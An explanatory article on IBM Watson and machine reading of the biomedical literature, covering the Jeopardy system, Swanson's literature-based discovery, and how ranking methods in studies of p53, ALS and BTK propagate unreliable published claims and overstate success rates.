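# IBM Watson and machine reading of the scientific literature: finding new knowledge and repeating unreliable claims

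## What was Watson, and what was it meant to do with the scientific literature?

IBM Watson is a question-answering computer system that IBM researchers built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against human champions, whom it beat in early 2011. It took questions in ordinary English, searched a large store of text and returned one short answer with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. IBM then gave the name to a family of commercial products, several of them for medicine and biology. The company proposed to scientists that such software could go through more papers than any person could and point to facts that the papers imply but nobody has tested.

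One worry is that many papers are wrong. A system that draws on them can misread a paper, or it can correctly read a paper whose finding is false. Better language software reduces only the first kind of error.

A *corpus* is the collection of texts that a system searches or learns from. Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson* gave the example of the published references on treating breast cancer. *Machine reading* uses software to turn the sentences in such texts into statements a computer can count, compare and combine. A *claim* is one such statement taken from a paper, for instance "drug A lowers the activity of gene B".

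### How Watson answered a quiz question

Watson played the match against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on January 14, 2011, at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown, New York. Ferrucci (2013), the computer scientist who led the project, watched from the audience and recalled the match as the end of almost four years of intensive work.

*Jeopardy!* is hard for a computer. Clues can be about any subject and often contain puns. Players have around three seconds to decide whether to buzz in and lose money for a wrong answer, so they need a good estimate of their chance of being right. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) reported that an older IBM question-answering system got 13% of a sample of 500 clues right, while winning human players were right on 85% to 95% of the clues they answered. The team stopped trying to adapt the old system and designed a new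 architecture, DeepQA.

Well before any game, the team loaded encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works into Watson's corpus, and software then added related passages from the web. Watson had no internet connection during play, so it could answer only from that corpus.

When a clue arrived, the system parsed it and looked for the word that named the kind of answer wanted, such as "country" or "liquid". It then ran many different searches and collected several hundred candidate answers. The designers wanted many candidates at this stage because the system could not recover a missing answer later. The right answer was in the top 250 for about 85% of questions. A quick filter cut the candidates to roughly a hundred. The system then searched again for each remaining candidate, adding it to the query, and passed the passages it found to more than 50 scoring programs.

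One example clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and a passage in the corpus stated that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words gives "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score, while one that analyzes who pardoned whom ranks Nixon higher. Other scorers checked dates or geography, and one rated the reliability of the passage's source. Watson used over a hundred separate analyses, from parsing to ranking, to produce an answer. Ferrucci (2010), in *Building Watson*, a slide presentation with the same title as the paper, put the number of scores for a single question in the hundreds of thousands.

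The last stage merged these into one number. In simplified form, each candidate's scores $f_1, \dots, f_n$ enter a weighted sum, and a logistic function turns the sum into a probability:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1f_1+\dots+w_nf_n)}}$$

A learning procedure set the weights $w$. The team ran the system on about 25,000 old clues for which it already knew the right and wrong answers, and the procedure found the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The real version stacked several such models and used different ones for different kinds of clue. Watson buzzed if the confidence of the best candidate exceeded a threshold.

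The weighting helped Watson answer a clue asking which country shares Chile's longest land border. Plain search scores favored Bolivia, because newspapers had often reported a border dispute between the two countries. Argentina, the correct answer, ranked first because it scored better on geography, on how closely passages matched the question, and on source reliability. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that by 2010, when the system attempted 70% of clues, it answered about 85% of those correctly. Using 2,880 processor cores instead of one cut the time to answer a question from two hours to between two and six seconds.

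### Answers on file and claims that nobody has made

Watson was designed to find answers that somebody had already written down. It could combine facts from separate texts to some extent. Given a clue about the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it could first identify the four and then determine which was farthest north. But the show's writers already knew the answer. If a system proposes that one protein acts on another and no paper has reported this, there is no known answer to check the proposal against. The system also lacks 25,000 marked examples from which to learn how much confidence a new proposal deserves. Jesse Hoey, a computer scientist who works on AI in health, told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ in June 2013 that *Jeopardy!* has "one and only one answer" and that it was unclear how Watson would cope with vaguer questions.

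The idea that the literature contains discoveries nobody has made is much older than Watson. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described it in his 1986 essay "Undiscovered Public Knowledge". He compared separate publications to puzzle pieces that different people designed independently, but that show a pattern none of them intended when fitted together. If one group of papers reports that A affects B, and another group, with different authors and readers, reports that B affects C, the two together suggest that A may affect C. No one has written this, and perhaps no one has thought of it. Looking for such links is now called *literature-based discovery*.

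If A affects B and B affects C, this only suggests that A affects C. A may affect B only at doses nobody takes, B may affect C in one tissue but not in another, or A may also act on C by a second route that cancels the first. Somebody still has to test the hypothesis in an experiment.

Swanson's best-known example connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and platelets less prone to clump. Papers on Raynaud's reported viscous blood and clumping platelets in patients. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and nobody had proposed treating the disease with fish oil until Swanson did. He made the connection largely by searching and reading, and only later built a program for the purpose, Arrowsmith, with Neil Smalheiser. Arrowsmith takes two sets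 of articles and lists the words and phrases that occur in the titles of both. The user then judges which of them are meaningful.

People often retell the fish oil case as a confirmed prediction. In 1988 Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial in 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. Swanson (1989) presented this result as support for the whole approach in a short letter to an information science journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*.

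The full report of the trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), has a narrower conclusion. Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers timed how long an attack took to begin. After six weeks, the median time in the fish oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not in those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease. Among primary patients, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.05 for that difference. A two-sided exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six.

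Later reviews did not strengthen the result. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) covered 20 randomized trials of various remedies, most of them negative, of poor quality and from before 1990. Three tested essential fatty acids, a category wider than fish oil, and the pooled analysis found no significant difference for any nutritional supplement. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* (2024) names no principal natural treatment and lists fish oil among the "other proposed" ones. Swanson showed that two unconnected literatures can together yield a hypothesis specific enough to test, but almost four decades later it is still unsettled whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's.

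### The case for letting a machine read

The argument for using machines to look for connections like Swanson's is mostly that there are too many papers for a person to read. According to IBM (2014), a research paper was published nearly every 30 seconds, or more than a million a year, while a typical researcher read about 23 a month. The company's example was p53, a protein that matters in many cancers and was by then the subject of some 70,000 papers. Reading them all at 23 a month would take more than 250 years. Olivier Lichtarge, a geneticist at Baylor College of Medicine who worked with IBM, calculated that even at five a day he would need nearly 38 years.

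People search for what they want to know rather than read all 70,000 papers about one protein. But a search returns only what someone thought to ask for, and Swanson's point was that the valuable links are ones nobody has thought to ask about. That is a better argument for reading everything than the number of papers, and IBM meant to read more or less everything. Ajay Royyuru, of the company's research laboratory, told The New York Times (2014) that Medline, the US government's index of biomedical papers, held about 23 million abstracts, and said, "We're taking all of it."

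IBM built Watson Discovery Advisor on this reasoning and announced it as a cloud service on August 28, 2014. IBM promised that it would find "previously unknown connections", remove researchers' "reliance on serendipity", and cut the time needed to test hypotheses and reach conclusions from months to days and from days to hours. The company also suggested uses outside science, in finance, law, border protection and recipe writing.

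The announcement named three research partners. IBM presented their projects as the same capability, but each partner wanted something different from Watson. Johnson & Johnson wanted it to extract the outcomes of clinical trials from published papers, a job that took three people an average of ten months per study. The papers state those outcomes, so the task was retrieval, as in *Jeopardy!*, with harder vocabulary. The New York Genome Center wanted help in choosing drugs for patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Bio-IT World's *Watson Goes to NYGC for On-the-Job Training in Oncology* (2014) described a plan to sequence the genome of each patient's tumor, then use its mutations as the starting point for a search through papers, drug databases and trial registries. This required inference as well as retrieval, since a paper may describe the mutation and a database the drug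 without anybody having tried the drug in a patient with that mutation. Only the Baylor group was looking for claims that no paper contained, in its case about new proteins that act on p53.

Some of the people training Watson had already seen it misread text. Craig Thompson, president of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, told CMAJ in 2013 that Watson had gone through every available medical textbook and most of the journals it could get a license for, and was by then as good as the hospital's fellows. He also said it had trouble with the word "suspicious". A radiology report that calls a shadow suspicious of lung cancer has not diagnosed lung cancer, and the software could not weigh the word correctly. It also made mistakes with family trees, so a father's lung cancer could be counted as the patient's own. Doctors found these errors by checking the output and corrected them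 in training, which they could do because any doctor knows what such sentences mean. It is much harder to tell whether a well-understood sentence in a journal is true, and the early critics were mostly concerned with that problem.

### The early objections

Silverstein (2011), a physician who also taught and worked in computing, published the post *IBM's Watson, Jeopardy, and "Revolutionizing Medicine"* on January 16, two days after the match and a month before it was televised. The post responded to Katharine Frase, an IBM vice president, who had told a reporter that a system like Watson could compare a patient's information with all the medical journals and other relevant information, then give a conclusion with its evidence. Silverstein asked who decides what is relevant, and wrote that the journals themselves suffered from conflicts of interest and ghostwriting. The post also quoted at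 length the abstract of John Ioannidis's 2005 paper "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False".

Ioannidis's core argument is arithmetic. Suppose the scientists in some field test 1,000 possible relationships, of which 100 are real, and accept a result when chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If their studies are large enough to detect 80% of real effects, they get 80 true positives and 45 false ones (5% of the other 900), so 64% of their positive findings are right. If the studies are small and detect only 20% of real effects, they get 20 true positives and the same 45 false ones, so only 31% are right. Flexible methods of analysis, financial interests and many teams competing for the same result lower that share further. Even a machine that reads the resulting papers without error takes in the false findings along with the true ones.

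Silverstein concluded "Garbage in, garbage out" and held that only human judgment and experience could deal with the problem. That last step is weaker than the rest of the argument, because physicians read the same journals and the same arithmetic applies to them. Ioannidis's argument also concerns individual findings, so it leaves open whether a system that compares thousands of papers could learn to tell the better ones from the worse. His claim that "most" published findings are false came from simulations with assumed inputs, so the actual failure rate in a given field has to be measured.

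Hersh, a professor of medical informatics at Oregon Health & Science University, discussed the problem in *Generalizability and Reproducibility of Scientific Literature and the Limits to Machine Learning*, an essay that cites work up to 2016. He granted that papers may be easier for a computer to process than patient records, because authors try to state their findings unambiguously and copy editors fix the grammar. But he doubted that their contents were reliable. Journals favor positive results, so the published record is a biased sample of what scientists have found. Drug companies that tried to repeat promising preclinical experiments often could not, and in several areas of medicine, later and usually larger studies had overturned the first ones. Hersh wanted the research to continue, but he wanted systems that claim to "ingest" the literature to be tested as new treatments are. He complained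 that IBM had published little about Watson beyond some conference abstracts.

IBM had the beginnings of an answer to the problem of unreliable sources. In March 2014 the news site Ars Technica reported that, for the New York Genome Center project, IBM had given Watson machine-readable lists of biochemical pathways from the National Institutes of Health and then used it to analyze the text of PubMed abstracts. The article said that Watson would learn over time to identify on its own which sources are consistently reliable. A poster on the forum LessWrong copied out the passage under the title *[Link] IBM to set Watson loose on cancer genome data* and asked for an explanation, writing that the idea that a program could tell which studies were good sounded incredible, "in both senses of the word".

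The short discussion that followed produced two accounts of what "reliable" might mean. A good study could be one whose findings agree with the rest of what the system has read, or one that experiment confirms. The reply that gave the first account also included some of the second, since it called for predictions based on the paper to come out right. The same reply ruled out having Watson examine whether the investigators had done their work properly. That seems right for a system fed on abstracts, which leave out most of what a reader would need to judge this. Royyuru had told Ars Technica that the team could add full articles later.

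A computer can check whether a paper agrees with others on the day it is published, without a laboratory. This will catch a stray result that hundreds of other papers contradict. But papers can also agree because they share a faulty method, or because journals rejected the ones that disagreed, and in those cases agreement measures the bias. Frequent mention in the news made Bolivia look like the answer to the question about Chile. Relying on agreement also counts against any finding that is both new and correct, which is a serious defect in a tool for making discoveries.

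Testing by experiment has neither fault, and it is closer to what DeepQA did on the quiz show, where the weight given to source reliability came from thousands of clues with known answers. One poster imagined that at the Genome Center, Watson would propose a therapy, doctors would try it, and the result would go back into the system to help judge the studies behind the proposal. These results would come slowly, one patient at a time, and would be hard to interpret, because a single recommendation may rest on dozens of papers and a patient can get worse for unrelated reasons. The Ars Technica passage did not specify which kind of reliability IBM meant, and nobody in the thread knew.

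## How did Watson turn abstracts into untested predictions?

The software that IBM and its partners used to look for new links in papers worked differently from the quiz system. A scientist gave it a few known cases, such as enzymes that other groups had shown to act on the protein p53. It returned a long list of other candidates, ranked by how closely the literature tied each one to the known cases. A high rank was a hypothesis that somebody still had to test.

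Researchers from IBM and Baylor College of Medicine presented the prototype, KnIT, in *Automated hypothesis generation based on mining scientific literature* (2014). KnIT used text mining like Watson's, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. IBM later sold Watson for Drug Discovery, a cloud service for early pharmaceutical research that included the same approach.

Three studies that used this software on different problems show most of how it worked. *Literature-based automated discovery of tumor suppressor p53 phosphorylation and inhibition by NEK2* (Choi, Dayaram and colleagues, 2018) looked for kinases that act on p53. A kinase is an enzyme that phosphorylates another protein, meaning that it attaches a phosphate group to it, which often switches the protein on or off. *Artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative disease research* (Bakkar, Kovalik and colleagues,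 2017) looked for proteins that go wrong in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. *Identification of pharmacodynamic biomarker hypotheses through literature analysis with IBM Watson* (Hatz, Spangler and colleagues, 2019), by a joint team from IBM and the German drug company Merck KGaA, looked for genes that respond when a drug blocks the enzyme BTK.

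All three worked from abstracts, so the software had no access to results found only in a paper's tables or supplement. Four of the top ten proteins in the ALS ranking had appeared in the supplementary tables of earlier experiments as possible partners of proteins involved in the disease.

### Finding the genes in a sentence

The software has to recognize gene names before it can count anything. Hatz and colleagues describe a dictionary that links about 461,000 names and spellings to some 37,500 human genes. It allows for small variations, such as a missing hyphen. The software does not distinguish a gene from the protein it encodes, because the task did not require it.

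Many gene names also mean something else, so IBM sorted the dictionary's entries into three groups. About 429,000 are unambiguous, such as "G protein-coupled receptor kinase 2". About 17,000 are ambiguous, such as "ATM", which is a gene involved in the response to DNA damage but can also stand for a cash machine or a unit of pressure. About 500 are very risky, such as "C1" and "C2", which may be labels of tables or figures in a scientific text.

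The software accepts unambiguous names immediately and passes the others to a naive Bayes classifier, a program that has learned from labeled examples which words tend to appear near real gene names and which near false ones. The classifier treats each surrounding word as a separate piece of evidence and combines them by multiplication. For example, "phosphorylation" in the same sentence would raise the odds that "ATM" is the gene, while "cash" would lower them. The classifier also uses the number of other gene names in the sentence and whether the words on either side are gene names. Hand-written rules then remove phrases that experts know mean something else.

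The software needs separate rules for authors' shorthand. "ERK1/2" means two genes, ERK1 and ERK2, and "GRK-1,3 and 5" means three, though only the first is written in full. When an abstract contains "angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE)", the software reads "ACE" as that enzyme throughout the document. It drops the definition before reading the next document, where the same letters may mean something else.

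These steps produced almost 34 million gene mentions from 28 million abstracts. In one of IBM's test sets, about 9% of the accepted mentions were wrong.

### One standard name for each gene

The software next maps every synonym to a standard name, so that the findings on one gene are grouped under a single entry. "D1" may mean dopamine receptor D1, whose standard name is DRD1, or leiomodin 1, whose standard name is LMOD1. The software compares the rest of the abstract with the words that usually accompany each gene, and chooses DRD1 if it finds "dopamine". It also uses the subject headings attached to Medline abstracts and a public catalog of what each gene does.

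If this step goes wrong, every later step treats a finding about one gene as a finding about another. The ALS ranking placed the protein hnRNPH2 sixth among nearly 1,500, but the laboratory then found little wrong with it in patients. Bakkar and colleagues suspected a mix-up of names. Earlier work had linked ALS to a closely related protein, which papers call hnRNPH or hnRNPH1, and the software had probably treated the two as one.

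### Counting words or extracting relations

The systems then described each gene in one of two ways. Choi and colleagues used word counts. They searched 21 million abstracts and found 240,000 that mention human kinases. For each kinase, they counted the relevant words in the abstracts about it to produce a vector, a long row of numbers with one number per word. The counts don't capture grammar, so "A activates B" and "B activates A" give the same vector.

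The other way, *relation extraction*, keeps some of the grammar. It finds which two things in a sentence are related, how, and in which direction. Watson for Drug Discovery used a catalog of trigger words that mapped both "inhibit" and "inhibits", for instance, to the standard relation "Regulation Negative". A parser worked out the sentence's grammatical structure, and a set of rules then found the gene that acts and the gene it acts on. From "p53 negatively regulates Notch1 activation", the software recorded p53 as the agent, Notch1 as the target and negative regulation as the relation.

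Scientific prose often expresses a relation with a noun instead of a verb. In "ATM-mediated phosphorylation of p53", the software uses a rule to connect ATM to the phosphorylation through the word "mediated", and records that ATM phosphorylates p53. It also records looser links. It takes a relation from bcl-2 to p53 from a sentence stating that the protein bcl-2 can "modulate transmembrane trafficking of p53", although the sentence is about how p53 moves across a membrane. Some relations, such as binding, have no direction.

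The record contains only an agent, a relation and a target. One example sentence in Hatz and colleagues describes results from an experiment in HeLa cells, a laboratory line of cancer cells, as "suggesting that Plk1 inhibits RSK1". The extracted relation is that Plk1 inhibits RSK1. It omits the word "suggesting" and the type of cell, although a user can open the original sentence and see them.

### Ranking by similar vocabulary

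Word counts lead to predictions through a comparison. If authors write about an unstudied kinase in much the same terms as about the known p53 kinases, the unstudied one may act on p53 as well. The usual measure of such likeness is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of two proteins, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the counts of word $k$ in the abstracts about each protein. The result is 0 if the two sets of abstracts share no words and 1 if they contain the same words in the same proportions. The denominator corrects for the amount of text, so a protein with ten abstracts can score 1 with a protein that has a thousand.

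Choi and colleagues calculated this for every pair among 259 kinases and linked the pairs whose similarity passed a threshold. They then marked the known p53 kinases in the resulting network and let the marks spread along the links. This is *graph diffusion*. The version that the ALS study cites comes from Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*. For a single kind of label it reads:

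$$F(t+1)=\alpha\,S\,F(t)+(1-\alpha)\,Y,\qquad S_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}}{\sqrt{D_{ii}D_{jj}}}$$

- $Y$ is a column with one number per protein: 1 for a known case and 0 for every other protein.
- $F(t)$ is the column of scores after $t$ steps, and $F(0)=Y$.
- $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between proteins $i$ and $j$. It is 0 if they have no link, and $W_{ii}=0$, so that no protein reinforces itself.
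- $D_{ii}$ is the sum of the strengths of all the links of protein $i$.
- $S$ is the table of link strengths after this rescaling, which the method needs for the scores to settle.
- $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of a score comes from the neighbors and how much from the original label.

At each step, every protein receives a share of its neighbors' scores, and the known cases also get back part of their original mark. Over many steps, the scores approach fixed values, $F^*=(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Zhou and colleagues showed that these values do not depend on the starting scores.

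A 0 in $Y$ can mean either that nobody has tested the protein or that a test found no effect, and the calculation treats both cases the same way.

### A worked example with five proteins

Take five invented kinases, K1 to K5. Experiments have shown that K1 phosphorylates some target protein, and the task is to rank the other four. Suppose only three words matter, and the abstracts contain them this often:

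| Kinase | "damage" | "mitosis" | "insulin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 (known case) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| K2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| K3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| K4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| K5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The similarity of K1 and K2 is $(4\times3+3\times4)/(5\times5)=0.96$, since each vector has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The same calculation gives 0.64 for K2 and K3, 0.96 for K3 and K4, 0.60 for K3 and K5, and 0.80 for K4 and K5. All other pairs fall below 0.5, the threshold for a link, so K1's only neighbor is K2.

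In this example, each similarity above the threshold is the strength of the link, and $\alpha=0.5$. The strengths of K1's links add up to 0.96 and those of K2's to 1.60, so $S_{12}=0.96/\sqrt{0.96\times1.60}=0.775$. After the first step, K2 has a value of $0.5\times0.775\times1=0.387$, K1 has a value of 0.5, and the other three are still at 0.

In the second step, the mark reaches K3 through K2. The links of K3 add up to 2.20, so $S_{23}=0.64/\sqrt{1.60\times2.20}=0.341$, and K3 receives $0.5\times0.341\times0.387=0.066$. K2 drops to 0.194 because K1 had only 0.5 to pass on this time. K4 and K5 get their first scores in the third step. The scores settle at 0.237 for K2, 0.046 for K3, 0.014 for K4 and 0.011 for K5. K3 ranks second because it resembles K2, which resembles K1, even though K3's similarity to K1 (0.48) was too low for a link.

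A sentence added to the corpus might falsely report that K5 responds to DNA damage, perhaps because somebody mislabeled a sample. Even if the software reads the sentence correctly, the count of "damage" for K5 goes from 0 to 1, and its row becomes 1, 0, 1.

The similarity between K5 and K1 rises from 0 to $4/(5\sqrt2)=0.57$, which is above the threshold, so K5 is now a direct neighbor of the known case. Its similarity to K4 falls from 0.80 to 0.57. Its similarity to K3 falls to 0.42, and that link disappears. The same calculation then gives the scores on the right:

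| Kinase | Step 2, original | Final, original | Step 2, with false sentence | Final, with false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 0.194 | 0.237 | 0.154 | 0.191 |
| K3 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| K4 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| K5 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.108 | 0.136 |

K5's score has risen about twelvefold, moving it from last place to second. K4's score has tripled, although nobody has written anything new about K4, because the mark now also reaches it through K5. K2's score has fallen by a fifth because K1 now divides its influence between two neighbors. The false sentence did not mention the target protein. The true sentence "K5 has no role in the response to DNA damage" would have added the same 1 to the same column, with the same results.

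K5 could easily be given a false link to K1 because the corpus contained so little about K5. If "insulin" had occurred with K5 100 times, one stray "damage" would have given it a similarity of 0.008 with K1, far too low for a link. Choi and colleagues included only kinases with at least ten abstracts, which gives some protection against such false links. The ALS study ranked every protein on its list that had at least one abstract.

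An error in the list of known cases can do more harm than one in the word counts. If a false paper led somebody to add K4 to the list as a second known case, then with the original corpus and the same word counts, K3 would rise from 0.046 to 0.227 and K5 from 0.011 to 0.193.

### Filling in missing relations

Hatz and colleagues started from the extracted relations instead. They arranged these relations in a table with a row for each gene that acts on another and a column for each gene acted on. A cell contains 1 if an abstract reports the relation. Most cells are empty, and the task is to predict which of them should contain a 1.

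Their method, matrix factorization, is also common in software that recommends films from what other viewers liked. It approximates the table $X$ by the product of two much smaller ones:

$$X_{ij}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{20}P_{ir}\,Q_{rj}$$

$X_{ij}$ is the cell for gene $i$ acting on gene $j$. The table $P$ holds 20 numbers for each acting gene, and $Q$ holds 20 for each target. These numbers have no meaning assigned in advance. The program holds $Q$ fixed and finds the $P$ that brings the products of $P$ and $Q$ closest to the cells of $X$. It then holds $P$ fixed and does the same for $Q$, and repeats both steps 20 times. A penalty on large numbers keeps the program from fitting chance patterns too closely.

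The two small tables, $P$ and $Q$, cannot store the large one, $X$, exactly. The team ranked 13,595 genes. With that many on each side, $X$ would have about 185 million cells, while $P$ and $Q$ together would have about 544,000. The fit therefore has to rely on patterns that many genes share, and those patterns also produce values for the empty cells. To score one relation, the program sets its cell to 0, even if a paper has reported the relation, then repeats the fit and reads the new value. It compares that value with the values of similar relations already reported.

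Suppose, for example, that papers report that genes A and B each act on X, Y and Z, and that gene C acts on X and Y. If the approximation may use one number per gene instead of 20, the best fit gives values between 0.79 and 1.08 for the eight reported relations and 0.58 for the unreported one, C acting on Z. A false report can also raise the score of an unreported relation. If the report that C acts on Y was false, removing it lowers the score for C acting on Z to 0.35.

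The software had found 103 genes in the abstracts that BTK acts on directly or indirectly. STAT3 was not one of them, but it came tenth in the ranking of all genes. The stated reason was that it resembled STAT1, one of the 103. STAT3 shared 273 of STAT1's 446 recorded connections to other genes.

Both methods rely on analogy. Swanson followed a chain of effects in his fish oil work, whereas the diffusion ranking puts a kinase near the top because people write about it as they write about the known cases. Matrix factorization comes closer to biology because it compares what genes reportedly do. Neither method supplies a mechanism, so scientists have to work out separately how BTK would affect STAT3.

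The analogies can still rank genes that tie in a simple count of the abstracts mentioning two genes together. Merck's experts had named 13 genes that they expected to respond to BTK. Six of these never appeared in an abstract with BTK, so a count ranks them equally with thousands of others. Matrix factorization ranked one of the six, EBI3, 124th out of 13,595 and another, IGKC, 10,558th.

Reasoning by analogy also misses proteins that matter for an unusual reason. In 2016 another group reported that the protein DDX58, which Watson had ranked 769th, is abnormal in ALS tissue. DDX58 is mostly known for detecting viruses inside cells, so papers on it look nothing like papers on the proteins that served as known cases.

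### What the calculation leaves out

Neither method has a variable for a study's design, its sample size, or whether anyone repeated the result. An observation in one patient and a trial in ten thousand can add the same counts to a vector and the same 1 to a table. The trial's abstract may well contain the word "randomized", but in a word vector that makes the protein look slightly more like other proteins that have been through trials, without giving the finding extra weight.

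Hatz and colleagues write in their methods section that a cell of the table contains 1 or 0, but in their results section they describe it as the number of articles that report the relation. If the program used the counts, a relation mentioned in 50 articles would have more weight than one mentioned in a single article, even if only one of the 50 reported an experiment and the other 49 referred to it in their introductions.

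Unlike the quiz system, these ranking methods do not learn how reliable a source is. Choi and colleagues wrote that their software selected "a reliable 130,000" abstracts, but the steps in their main text concern names and words, and none assesses the quality of an experiment. Hatz and colleagues wrote that their method's biggest shortcoming was that it "lacks a validation mechanism" to check whether a hypothesis is likely to be true. They hoped to add information from outside the literature, and to filter relations by species and by whether the experiment was done in a living animal or in a dish.

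The mathematics could account for study quality by giving each link or cell a weight, with a higher weight for a large trial than for a small experiment. Somebody would first have to obtain those weights for millions of abstracts.

### Proteins with no papers and proteins with thousands

A protein that no abstract mentions has a vector of zeros. Its cosine similarity to anything is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it cannot be placed in the network. Its row and column in the table of relations are empty, so the fit has no data for it. Bakkar and colleagues began with 1,542 RNA-binding proteins but could rank only 1,478, because the other 64 had no abstract. The ten-abstract requirement excluded many more proteins from Choi and colleagues' work. Their network had 259 kinases, while The Hospitalist put the number of known human kinases at more than 500. This method cannot identify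 a kinase that almost nobody has studied, though that could be the most interesting discovery of all.

The opposite problem, which is harder to see, is that both methods can give something a higher score because people chose to study it. Lichtarge told The Hospitalist that scientists' hypotheses may be biased because nobody can read everything. IBM's technical paper on Watson for Drug Discovery, *Hybrid natural language processing for high-performance patent and literature mining*, promised that the software would find connections "in an unbiased manner". The software doesn't favor any theory, but it works from a record of what people chose to study.

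In matrix factorization, if many papers report that other genes act on gene G, the column for G is full of ones and the fit gives G large numbers in $Q$. Multiplying these by the numbers for almost any other gene yields a high score, even where nobody has looked for a relation. The top five genes in the BTK ranking were AKT1, NFKB1, TNF, IFNA1 and TP53, which is the gene for the heavily studied p53. All but TNF were already on record as responding to BTK. TNF appeared with BTK in 49 abstracts, so an immunologist could easily have suggested it without a computer. Such genes may rank high because they really do respond to a great many things, or because they have been studied more. A ranking based only on the literature cannot separate these explanations.

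Diffusion over word vectors can still favor much-studied proteins, even though cosine similarity cancels the quantity of text. A much-studied protein tends to appear in papers on many subjects, so its mixed vocabulary can resemble that of many other proteins and is likely to give it more links. How much these links help depends on $\alpha$, which Zhou and colleagues fixed at 0.99 in their experiments. In the worked example with the original corpus, K3 has the strongest links overall. At $\alpha = 0.99$ it therefore overtakes K2, by 0.179 to 0.165, even though K2 is the only direct neighbor of the known case.

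Zhou and colleagues designed the method for a different task, choosing among several labels for the same item, such as deciding whether a message was about baseball or hockey. This effect does much less harm there, because an item with many links gets higher scores for all the labels, so the number of links hardly affects the choice. But candidate proteins are ranked by comparing different items' scores for the same label, so the number of links can decide the order.

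## Did Watson's predictions hold up in the laboratory?

Some of Watson's predictions held up. Laboratory work on one of its rankings produced good evidence that the enzyme NEK2 acts on p53, and weaker evidence for five other enzymes. Work on another ranking found several proteins that differ between people who died of ALS and people who did not. The success rates that IBM and its partners published are harder to interpret. Some of the tests were easier than they look, and the main studies lacked comparisons that would show how much the software added.

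### Predicting what other groups had already found

In a *retrospective test*, researchers give a system only the papers published up to some past date, then check whether it gives a high rank to the links that scientists discovered later. In a *prospective test*, they make the prediction and then run the experiment. The first published test of KnIT, the IBM and Baylor prototype, was retrospective.

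According to Baylor's press release, published by Medical Xpress as *Study shows promise in automated reasoning, hypothesis generation over complete medical literature* (2014), from papers up to 2003, KnIT extracted 74 kinases that might act on p53. Scientists already knew that ten of them did, and KnIT used those ten to rank the other 64. Over the following decade, other groups found that nine of the 64 phosphorylate p53. KnIT had predicted seven of the nine.

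The release does not define "predicted", and the strength of the result depends heavily on the definition. If a kinase only had to rank in the top half of the 64, a random ordering would place seven or more of the nine there about 7% of the time. If it had to rank in the top quarter, a random ordering would do so about once in 2,000 tries. The list of 74 also missed many of the later discoveries. By 2014 scientists knew of 33 kinases that modify p53, and according to Medical Xpress they had found only half of them by 2003. That leaves about 16 later discoveries, of which only nine were on KnIT's list.

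The result sounded better in a later retelling. Laura Haas, who directed the IBM laboratory involved, described it at a conference in December 2016. As Live Science's *Will Artificial Intelligence Be the Next Einstein?* reported it, the software named nine kinases, other researchers confirmed seven of them over the next decade, and experiments confirmed the remaining two about a year later, which would make all nine predictions correct. In Baylor's account, other people discovered nine kinases, and KnIT missed two of them. The two new kinases in Live Science's version seem to be a separate result. In *Computer's speed reading advantage*, Wei quoted at the time a New Scientist article that mentions them in addition to the seven and adds that first laboratory tests were positive but that the team wanted to repeat them.

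IBM's announcement of August 28, 2014 also went further than the evidence, by comparing untested candidates with confirmed discoveries. According to IBM, Watson's analysis had led the Baylor researchers "in a matter of weeks" to six potential proteins to target for new research, while over the previous 30 years scientists had averaged one similar discovery a year. The six were candidates for future experiments, which are much quicker to find than to confirm, whereas experiments had already shown that the earlier proteins acted on p53. *Automated hypothesis generation based on mining scientific literature*, published the same week, was more careful. Its abstract describes the laboratory experiments as "ongoing" and concludes that the kinases "may indeed" phosphorylate p53. The full laboratory results came out four years later.

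Even with better reporting, retrospective tests would count a prediction as right only if somebody later published the link. They would therefore score a true link that nobody looked for as a mistake and a false link that somebody published as a success. Scientists also choose experiments partly by analogy with what they already know, which is how KnIT ranks kinases, so the system can score well by predicting what scientists will decide to study. That has some value, but it is different from finding links they would have missed.

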